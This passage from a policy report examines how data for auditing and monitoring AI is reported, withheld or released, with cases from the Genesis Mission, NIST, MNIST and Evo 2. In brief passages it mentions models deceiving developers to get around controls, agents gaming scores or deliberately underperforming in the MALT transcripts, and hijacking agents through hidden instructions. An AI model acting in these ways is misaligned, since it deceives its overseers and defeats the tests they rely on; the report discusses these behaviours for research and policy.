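Reporting laws can fill some of these gaps by making companies report failures that never reach the news. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to tell national authorities about serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The EU has revised parts of the Act's timetable, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), so starting dates in older guides may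 be wrong.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such an incident might be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

The public won't see most of these reports. California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymous yearly summary, starting in 2027. The EU's authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports they receive. The Californian reports would therefore remain unpublished however many people requested them.

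Crash reporting for driverless cars shows that a regulator can publish more. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving systems, and it regularly publishes the reports as a table. Companies can ask it to withhold details they consider confidential, and some have done so for the written account of the crash. Researchers can compare the date, place and severity of crashes, but they may not learn why a car failed to stop.

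### Public chat logs and agent transcripts

Incident reports describe failures that somebody noticed. Chat logs also include ordinary use, so researchers can look for problems that nobody reported and estimate how common they are. Researchers built two public collections by running their own free chat services and asking users to agree to the release of their conversations.

| Collection | Size | What it contains |
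|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | Chats with 25 models, April to August 2023 |
| WildChat | 1 million conversations at first, about 4.8 million in the 2025 version | Chats with OpenAI's models |
| MALT | Nearly 11,000 transcripts | AI agents attempting test tasks |

Anyone can download about 3.2 million of WildChat's 4.8 million conversations, but access to those that software flagged as toxic is restricted. The collection is still tiny compared with commercial use. Its first version contained about 2.5 million exchanges, while by mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. That version therefore covers roughly as much use as ChatGPT had in a minute and a half.

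The users in LMSYS-Chat-1M aren't typical either. They found a research demonstration online and knew that researchers might publish what they wrote. People seeking a chatbot's help with a divorce or an illness would have good reason to avoid it. The dataset also covers only 2023, so it doesn't show how newer models behave.

MALT is a dataset of AI agent transcripts from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Reviewers labelled transcripts in which an agent did something that could spoil a test, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring or deliberately doing badly. Researchers can use the labels to check whether monitoring software catches this behaviour. Many of the transcripts come from agents that METR had told to behave this way, and all come from tests, so they can't show how often agents cheat at real jobs. Only the companies running the agents could work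 that out from their logs.

### Why companies withhold data, and what auditors reply

Privacy is the strongest reason for withholding chat logs. People type names, addresses and medical histories into chatbots, and removing the names may not be enough to keep users anonymous. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one woman from her searches.

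Auditors reply that they don't always need to publish raw data, or even see it. In the Irish survey, 57% of respondents expected to ask for anonymous records about individuals and 45% for totals or summaries. A company can also let researchers work on its data inside a secure system and take away only their results. But only 39% of respondents had access to such a system at their institution, so somebody would have to pay for more systems.

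Platforms also argued that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly. In the September talk that Bruns summarised, Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell data. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that researchers are careful. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with data that an academic had collected through a Facebook app. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept strict safeguards even after their own refusal, and say that as citizens they would be disappointed without them.

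Trade secrets are harder to judge from outside, because only the company knows what a rival could learn from its records. The Digital Services Act lets a company ask for changes to a request that would expose confidential information, but the company has to propose another way to provide the data. Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements. These measures protect the company but may leave other researchers unable to check the results.

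The last reason is misuse. Detailed records of successful attacks on a chatbot could help the next attacker, and test questions about dangerous biology could give readers dangerous knowledge. The most sensitive questions were removed from WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for weapons, before it was published. Auditors can reply that defenders need to see attacks too, and that a company could share them privately with other developers and trusted testers. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold records of attacks, but not to hide how often a model fails, because a failure rate doesn't tell anyone how to make the model fail.

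### Do users' requests neglect safety data?

Weak demand mostly does not limit the supply of public evaluation data. Developers ask for this data, build it and use it, and much of what remains private is withheld so that it stays useful.

The claim holds up better for auditing data, but low interest is only part of the reason. None of the four organisations whose replies to the White House appear above asked for auditing data in 2019. When the EU created a route specifically for studying risks, many researchers were interested, and 55% of those in the Irish survey expected to request data about platforms' systems or governance, but few then applied. This suggests that applying is too hard. The survey can't show how researchers' demand compares with commercial demand, because it didn't include companies.

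Researchers lack monitoring data mainly because the companies that run AI services hold it. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which researchers have used widely, came from chat services run by two academic teams. The teams probably would not have run these services if they could have obtained a representative sample of ChatGPT's logs.

| Why the data is scarce | Example | What could help | Could a public portal do it? |
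|---|---|---|---|
| Few people ask | A city's unlisted records of an AI inspection program | List the records, make requests easier, or release them unasked | Mostly |
| A company holds it | A commercial chatbot's logs | Reporting laws, access rights or terms in contracts | No |
| Publication would do harm | Test answers or private conversations | Vetted access, summaries or delayed release | Only by publishing descriptions and taking applications |

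Some data is scarce for more than one of these reasons. A law that gave researchers access to chat logs would overcome a company's refusal to share them, but a portal still couldn't publish the conversations safely. Limiting access to vetted researchers would protect users' privacy, but without a legal duty to share the logs, the company could still refuse.

Contracts are probably the easiest remedy for an agency to use on its own. If a transport agency buys an AI system to select trucks for inspection, it can require the vendor to hand over a record of every decision. The agency would then hold the auditing data and could publish it like any other dataset, after removing details that would help a truck operator avoid inspection.

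An agency could also find out which problem it has by recording why each request fails. If it lists the truck records and requests arrive within a few months, people hadn't known about them. If requests arrive but the vendor has the records, the agency needs a better contract. If it has the records but its lawyers keep blocking publication on privacy grounds, it should fund a secure room for auditors before spending more on the portal.

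## Attempts to steer AI by choosing which data to release or withhold

Governments can also try to decide which AI capabilities come first by choosing which data to prepare, pay for or withhold. This is called differential data provisioning, and it is harder than answering requests. Officials have to identify the right data and control it, or their choice changes little. Their choice also has to make a difference to what data is available, since a company might supply the same data anyway. The data has to benefit mostly the use they intended. And the policy has to survive elections and budget cuts, because a good dataset can take years to build.

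The large programmes of 2025 and 2026 steer AI towards chosen fields of science rather than safety, but they still give some idea of how well governments do on each of these five tests.

### The 26 challenges of the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it through its 17 national laboratories. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department chose 26 challenges for AI to work on, including fusion power, critical minerals, the electricity grid and the production of nuclear weapons.

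IFP, a think tank, wrote before the first awards that the challenges were "largely drawn from existing research projects" at the laboratories. The nuclear power challenge, for example, builds on simulations of reactors at Idaho National Laboratory. Choosing challenges this way resembles releasing whatever data is convenient. The laboratories know their own data well, which helps them choose, but some of the work would probably have gone ahead without the mission.

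The public had little say in the choice of fields. In January 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) called for input by March 4. In its announcement, the department asked about research partnerships, training scientists to use AI and strategies for meeting the challenges, but not about which challenges to choose or which data to release.

None of the 26 challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* is about evaluating or monitoring AI itself. Four of the nuclear-security challenges include checks on AI as features of the tools they describe. Two call for red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A third calls for audit logs in a system that runs experiments, and the fourth calls for audit logs and tests of AI outputs in a system that automates safety paperwork. These checks could lead to useful methods, but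 outsiders may never see the records because much of the work involves classified data.

The department does have people working on evaluation. Slides titled *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) list "Model Evaluation" and "Safety and Security" teams in the consortium that builds the mission's AI models. One of the four extra funding topics is cybersecurity for AI-driven research. This work should make the mission's own systems safer, but it doesn't commit the department to releasing data that outsiders could use to check AI systems.

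### From challenges to datasets

In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects, including 168 led by universities and 87 led by national laboratories (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). In October it added twelve larger awards worth $159 million. One of them, led by the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train AI models. The purpose is to engineer resilient crops and sustainable microbes, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

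The RNA project is the mission's clearest example of steering through data. RNA molecules fold into shapes, as proteins do, but scientists have measured far fewer RNA shapes than protein shapes. The measurements are expensive, so other groups are probably less likely to produce this data on their own than to collect text from the web. The benefits are harder to confine to crops and microbes, because a model that predicts RNA shapes well would also help people design medicines and could be applied to viruses, many of which have RNA genomes.

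The department controls the data that its own laboratories produce, but some challenges also need data from outside. It acknowledges that utilities hold critical grid data and are risk-averse. For the buildings challenge, it plans to work with building owners and construction companies that have data.

The department also asked outsiders for data when it announced the Genesis Open Models Initiative on August 7, inviting contributions to a family of scientific AI models that anyone will be able to download (Department of Energy, 2026). The first deadline for applications to contribute pretraining data was August 14, and the department wanted selected contributors to deliver the data by August 28 (Department of Energy, 2026). With a week to apply, an organisation can offer little except data it has already prepared. Later rounds, expected every three months, give organisations more time to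 prepare new data.

A separate track covers material for later stages of training. It combines reinforcement learning tasks with "held-out evaluations", scoring rules and programs that check answers. Because the track includes both tasks and evaluations, the teams that receive them are responsible for keeping the evaluations out of their training data. The department says it particularly wants research work that standard AI tests cover poorly. Tasks based on that work would fill a gap in evaluation and, if also used in training, would make AI capable of the work sooner.

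The first model, Genesis-Science-1, could produce good monitoring data. According to the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the system will record the prompts, tool calls, code changes and conclusions of each run, and people will approve decisions about safety and publication. The department plans to release the model's weights, a technical report and some demonstration material, but it hasn't promised to publish the logs. Releasing even a sample of them, with sensitive details removed, would give outsiders a rare record of an AI agent doing real work.

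### Money and politics

The Department of Energy (2026) reported in July that partners had committed more than $800 million to the mission in computing, access to models, expertise and funding. That is much more than the $293 million call for projects, but some partners, such as OpenAI and NVIDIA, already work on AI for science and might have spent part of the money there anyway. IFP notes that private companies lead in building scientific AI models, and advises the department to keep producing datasets with its particle accelerators and other large instruments, which companies would struggle to replace.

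The Biden administration proposed a similar effort, called FASST, that never got beyond planning. The Genesis Mission has gone much further, mostly with money from the Energy Department's regular budget. The Trump administration also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office to support it. When IFP wrote, the House had signalled it wouldn't provide the money and the Senate was still deliberating.

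IFP wants the department to concentrate on fewer challenges, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. But each challenge supports work at particular laboratories, and members of Congress defend the laboratories in their own states, so a long list is easier to maintain than a short one. Adding AI monitoring as a 27th challenge might meet little resistance, but taking money from the other 26 to pay for it would be much harder.

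### User numbers in the National Science Foundation's programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, leaves more of the choice of datasets to researchers. NSF expects to spend $60 million to $100 million through *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)* (2026) on 25 to 50 awards for making existing scientific datasets more useful to AI. Applicants propose the datasets, and review panels judge them. The first deadline was November 4, so it is too early to say which fields will benefit.

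None of the five suggested topics concerns evaluating or monitoring AI. The closest is software that judges whether old datasets are ready for AI. Applicants can propose other topics, so a computer scientist could propose to improve a collection of AI test results. However, the programme won't pay for collecting new data, and little data exists on many kinds of AI failure.

Reviewers must also consider the size, commitment and breadth of the communities that would benefit, so demand matters even though officials set the programme's priorities. Suppose 4,000 astronomers use a star catalogue and 40 researchers use records of AI agents' mistakes. The catalogue has the advantage on size, even if the 40 researchers' work protects millions of people. An applicant could argue that those millions are part of the community that benefits, but reviewers would have to accept a broad definition of "community".

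According to NSF, many research datasets could answer new questions but aren't ready for automated systems to use. The programme could help prepare data that would otherwise stay that way, since a scientist who has finished a project rarely has money to document the data for strangers.

### Fixed lists and open-ended promises

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is much less specific. In one line, the White House asks Congress to pay for putting federal datasets into AI-ready formats "for use in training AI models and systems". The line names no fields and, unlike memorandum M-25-05, doesn't mention data for testing and measuring AI. Elsewhere, the White House asks Congress to make sure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models. Those agencies could use that capacity to build good tests, but they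 would have little reason to publish them.

Unlike the White House recommendations, the European Union's rules on which data to release are binding. Its 2019 Open Data Directive set out six categories of high-value data: geospatial, earth observation and environment, meteorological, statistics, companies and company ownership, and mobility. A regulation then specified the datasets, which public bodies must generally offer free of charge and in machine-readable form. There is no category for records of AI systems, although a dataset about road accidents could fall under one of the six.

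The regulation does well on control, because it covers data that public bodies already hold. Its additionality is also clear where those bodies used to charge for the data, as some company registers did. But the process was slow. The directive set out a broad list of categories in 2019, the regulation followed in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and the obligations took effect in June 2024. The European Commission can add categories, but a process that takes five years would have trouble keeping up with AI.

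The EU directive also takes demand into account, telling the Commission to consider how many users, especially small companies, a dataset would benefit and whether it would help generate revenue. Like the NSF's criterion, this favours data with many direct users.

A 2021 proposal from the Day One Project, which collects policy ideas for the US government, called for a National AI for Good Initiative. Agencies and researchers would have looked for socially valuable uses of AI that lacked data, then built or linked the datasets. This comes closer than a list of categories does to testing whether a lack of data is what prevents a use. The government never set up the initiative under that name, though the Genesis Mission and the NSF now do parts of the work. The proposal, too, was mainly about using AI and included little on checking it.

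### How a handwriting test became MNIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, has built shared tests for software for decades. Its best-known collection of data has helped people build AI at least as much as measure it.

In the late 1980s the Census Bureau wanted software that could read handwritten forms, and it asked NIST to help create a dataset to assess the options (Wagstaff, 2025, *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*). NIST collected handwriting from thousands of Census field staff, and from 500 high school students in Maryland to test programs on a new group of writers. A first evaluation of 46 programs from 26 organisations found the students' writing significantly harder for them to read.

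A few years later, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges rearranged the digits into a collection called MNIST, for Modified NIST. They wanted the training and test sets to resemble each other, so they put both groups of writers into each. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traces the digits back to their origins. Digits from 250 of the students went into the training set and those from the other 250 into the test set, so half of NIST's difficult test became training material.

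This made MNIST a fairer way to compare learning methods, which was its purpose from the start, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). But a good score no longer showed whether a program could read the handwriting of an unfamiliar group of writers. Researchers used MNIST for decades, and the best programs now misread only 13 of its 10,000 test digits. Others returned to NIST's larger collection for new material, including the letters in *EMNIST* (2017).

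The Census Bureau wanted a program that worked, and the test was a means to that end, so it is too simple to say that a safety test leaked into training. *NIST Special Database 19* (Grother, 2008) describes the final collection as NIST's "entire corpus of training materials" for reading handwriting. NIST's data also probably made only a limited difference, because researchers already had a set of digits from the postal service.

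Decades of reuse did less harm to MNIST than one might expect. Its makers had published only 10,000 of 60,000 test digits, and Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000. A neural network that misread 0.82% of the published digits misread 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. The published test made the network look somewhat better than it was, but the ranking of different methods stayed broadly reliable because comparing them on the same digits cancels out much of the luck. The researchers also avoided contamination by keeping the test digits out of training.

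MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, left out who had written each one, which made it harder to audit programs trained on it. Researchers later had to recover this information by matching images. Wagstaff used it to assemble ZIP Codes, each in one person's handwriting, and looked for differences between places. One common type of program misread 7% of the codes overall but 13% of those in Puerto Rico. Writers were assigned to codes at random, so the gap comes from the digits in the codes and not from how Puerto Ricans write. A postal service using the program would still lose more of their mail. Wagstaff believes this was the first time anyone had checked a digit reader for geographical bias, and it came about thirty years after MNIST appeared.

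NIST's tests have sped up other capabilities as well. Since 1992 it has run the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly comparison of search systems on shared documents and questions. In a 2010 study for NIST, the research institute RTI International credited the conference with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. The figure is rough because it relies on experts' judgement of what would have happened without the conference. But it suggests that an agency paying for evaluation data should expect to speed up progress on whatever the data measures.

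### Tests that developers never see

Developers submit face recognition software to NIST, which tests it on government photographs that the developers never receive. In 2019 NIST used this arrangement to compare the accuracy of 189 algorithms across race, sex and age. Many falsely matched photographs of Asian and Black people much more often than photographs of white people. Developers can use such results to look for the cause of the errors, but they can't train their software on the test photographs.

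The arrangement depends on developers' cooperation, which they have a commercial reason to give because a good ranking helps them sell. It also costs more than posting a file online, because NIST has to run every test itself.

Distributing photographs is riskier, even with a signed agreement. NIST also distributed 3,248 mugshots that the FBI had shared with it in the 1990s for research. Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18* reports that, after questions about minors in the set, NIST paused distribution and told recipients to remove those images, as their agreements required. NIST could demand this because it knew who had signed. An agency usually wouldn't know who had downloaded an open file, and even a signed agreement doesn't prove that every copy has been deleted.

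The American and British governments now have institutes that test advanced AI. Much of what these institutes have released is software and methods. The UK's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and a public collection of more than 100 tests that work with it. In 2025 it added ControlArena, a set of environments for testing ways to stop AI agents from doing harm. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gave combined results from testing more than 30 models.

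In January 2025 the American institute, which is part of NIST, released new tests of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. On one agent, the strongest older attack worked 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%, so the older test had made the agent look much safer than it was. That September the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests.

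These institutes don't have to wait for requests, and some of their work would be hard for others to replace, particularly tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. A public test of programming skill adds less, because universities and companies make many of them. Both institutes have continued through changes in political priorities, though both were renamed in 2025 to remove the word "safety".

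### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Attempts to steer AI by withholding data have so far mostly come from AI developers. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. They left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, to make the model less useful for creating dangerous viruses. As intended, the model did poorly on those viruses.

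The exclusion was less robust against deliberate attempts to undo it. Evo 2's weights are public, and other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. This fits the protein experiments, in which supplying the missing data cost less than $100. Leaving data out can make a model less dangerous in the hands of someone who uses it as released, but it offers much less protection against someone with the weights, the missing data and some expertise. A company that keeps its weights private can at least refuse to fine-tune a model on such data.

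The Arc Institute also controlled only its own training set. The genomes remain in public databases that scientists around the world use and copy, so no government could now withdraw them. The additionality test applies in reverse here, because withholding data has an effect only if nobody else will supply it. Withholding viral data also makes a model less useful for developing vaccines or tracking outbreaks.

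Under a proposal called graded access, scientists would sort new biological data by hazard before releasing it, much as laboratories are sorted by biosafety level. Nearly all of it would stay open. A small part, such as measurements of what makes a virus more dangerous, would go only to approved users, perhaps inside a secure computing system. The US National Institutes of Health has run controlled access to human genetic data since 2007, which shows that such a system can be administered. But the main purpose of the NIH controls is to protect privacy, and a single leak of hazardous data could do harm that penalties couldn't undo.

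Officials would also have to recognise hazardous data before publication, when they know least about it. If they classified too much data as hazardous, vaccine researchers would wait months for harmless files. If laboratories in one country followed the rule while laboratories elsewhere published similar results, the rule would mainly slow down that country's own scientists.

### The cases compared

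| Case | Right data? | Control? | Additionality? | Does the benefit stay with the intended use? | Can the policy last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Partly, from existing projects | Laboratory data only | Best for costly measurements | Only partly | Depends on Congress |
| NSF AI Datasets | Expert review helps | Shared with applicants | Likely for neglected data | Not by design | Yearly, if funds allow |
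| EU high-value datasets | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Where data was closed or cost money | No, anyone may use it | Yes, as binding law |
| NIST handwriting data | Yes, for a clear task | Until release | Limited | No | Yes |
| NIST face recognition tests | Yes | Yes | High | Mostly | So far |
| Government AI institutes | Probably | Their own tests | Best for classified subjects | If tests stay private | So far |
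| Leaving viruses out of Evo 2 | Fairly well | The training set only | Low for public genomes | Partly | Voluntary |
| Graded access to biological data | Hard to judge early | For new data | If others also comply | Mostly, without leaks | Untested |

Most of these entries are judgements from a single case, and nobody has measured whether any of the programmes changed the order in which capabilities arrived. The hardest criterion for open data to meet seems to be limiting the benefit to the intended use. The face recognition tests meet it well because the data never leaves NIST. For evaluation data, a government may therefore have more influence by running a test than by publishing one.

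Auditing and monitoring data are more promising for open release, since they are of limited use for building other systems.

### Do officials choose worse than users?

Critics of steering can cite much of this record. Officials at the Department of Energy ended up with 26 priorities, most of them close to the laboratories' existing work. The EU's list took years to come into force. Officials also face pressure to spread money across states and to favour projects they can announce, which have little to do with the value of the data. People who request a dataset, by contrast, at least know what they want to do with it.

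The division between officials and users isn't always clear. NIST built its handwriting collection because another agency had a specific problem, so the user was a government office. In the NSF programme, researchers suggest datasets, other experts review them and officials make the final choice. This process draws on researchers' knowledge without selecting datasets by the number of requests.

Choosing safety-relevant data may also be easier than choosing data for a scientific breakthrough, because officials who want to speed up materials science have to guess which measurements a future model will need. To let people audit AI systems, officials need to know which systems the government uses, what it uses them to decide and whom they could harm. A transport agency can find this out from its own contracts.

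Nobody has directly compared letting users choose which data to release with letting officials choose. An agency could do this by having users pick half of its next forty datasets and officials the other half, with the same budget for each half, and asking independent reviewers some years later how people had used the data. Counting downloads alone would unfairly favor the users' half, so the reviewers would also have to look at who benefited.

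### Reserving part of the budget for safety

An agency could follow users' requests for most of its releases and let officials reserve a share for safety-relevant data. No agency is known to have tried this, but the invented transport example gives an idea of what an agency would gain.

The agency can prepare three of six datasets. Suppose it chooses two by requests and reserves the third place for the safety-relevant dataset that officials value most. It then releases the camera images, the bus and train positions, and the crash reports, worth 50 + 45 + 62 = 157 units. Choosing by requests alone would yield 130 units, and choosing by total benefit would yield 167. If the safety-relevant datasets bring half as much benefit to others as assumed, the crash reports are worth 32 units and the total falls to 127.

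The agency therefore gains 27 units if officials are right and loses 3 if they are wrong. If those are the only two possibilities, the reserved place breaks even on average when officials are right one time in ten. If they choose all three datasets, they need to be right about one time in three to break even.

If the agency also fills the reserved place by number of requests, it releases the graded driving scenarios, the most requested of the three safety-relevant datasets. The total is then 133 units, only 3 more than with no reserved place. Developers already ask for evaluation data such as these scenarios, so it could easily use up the whole reserved share. The agency could avoid this by reserving the place for auditing and monitoring data.

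Reserving a share of research funding has precedent. A 1993 law required the National Institutes of Health to set aside at least 5% of its genome research budget for ethical questions, and that programme has lasted for decades. The same share of the $293 million Genesis call would have been about $14.7 million, close to the department's $15 million limit for a single large award.

An agency could instead give some requests more weight, as Toronto did for planned uses. For example, it could multiply every request for safety-relevant data by ten. In the transport example, the driving scenarios would then score 80, the inspection decisions 50, the camera images 40 and the crash reports 20. The crash reports would still not be chosen, although they bring the largest total benefit, because two requests are too few even when multiplied by ten. Nobody seems to have tried such weights for AI safety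 either.

An agency could also hold back a test set whenever it releases training data. For example, it could publish 90,000 of its 100,000 labelled camera images and keep the rest for tests. Organisers of AI contests have long kept test answers secret in this way, but no agency appears to have made it a general rule for its releases.

When data helps attackers as well as defenders, an agency could release it to defenders first. Software security researchers commonly do this by telling a company about a flaw weeks or months before publishing it. In the fraud example, the agency could give its records to banks in month 14 and publish them in month 20. The banks would have their detector in month 16, and criminals couldn't use the records to start the fraud before month 18, provided no bank leaked them. Small banks and independent researchers would need early access too, or the policy would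 mostly protect customers of the largest banks. Agencies haven't yet tried this approach to timing data releases for AI either.
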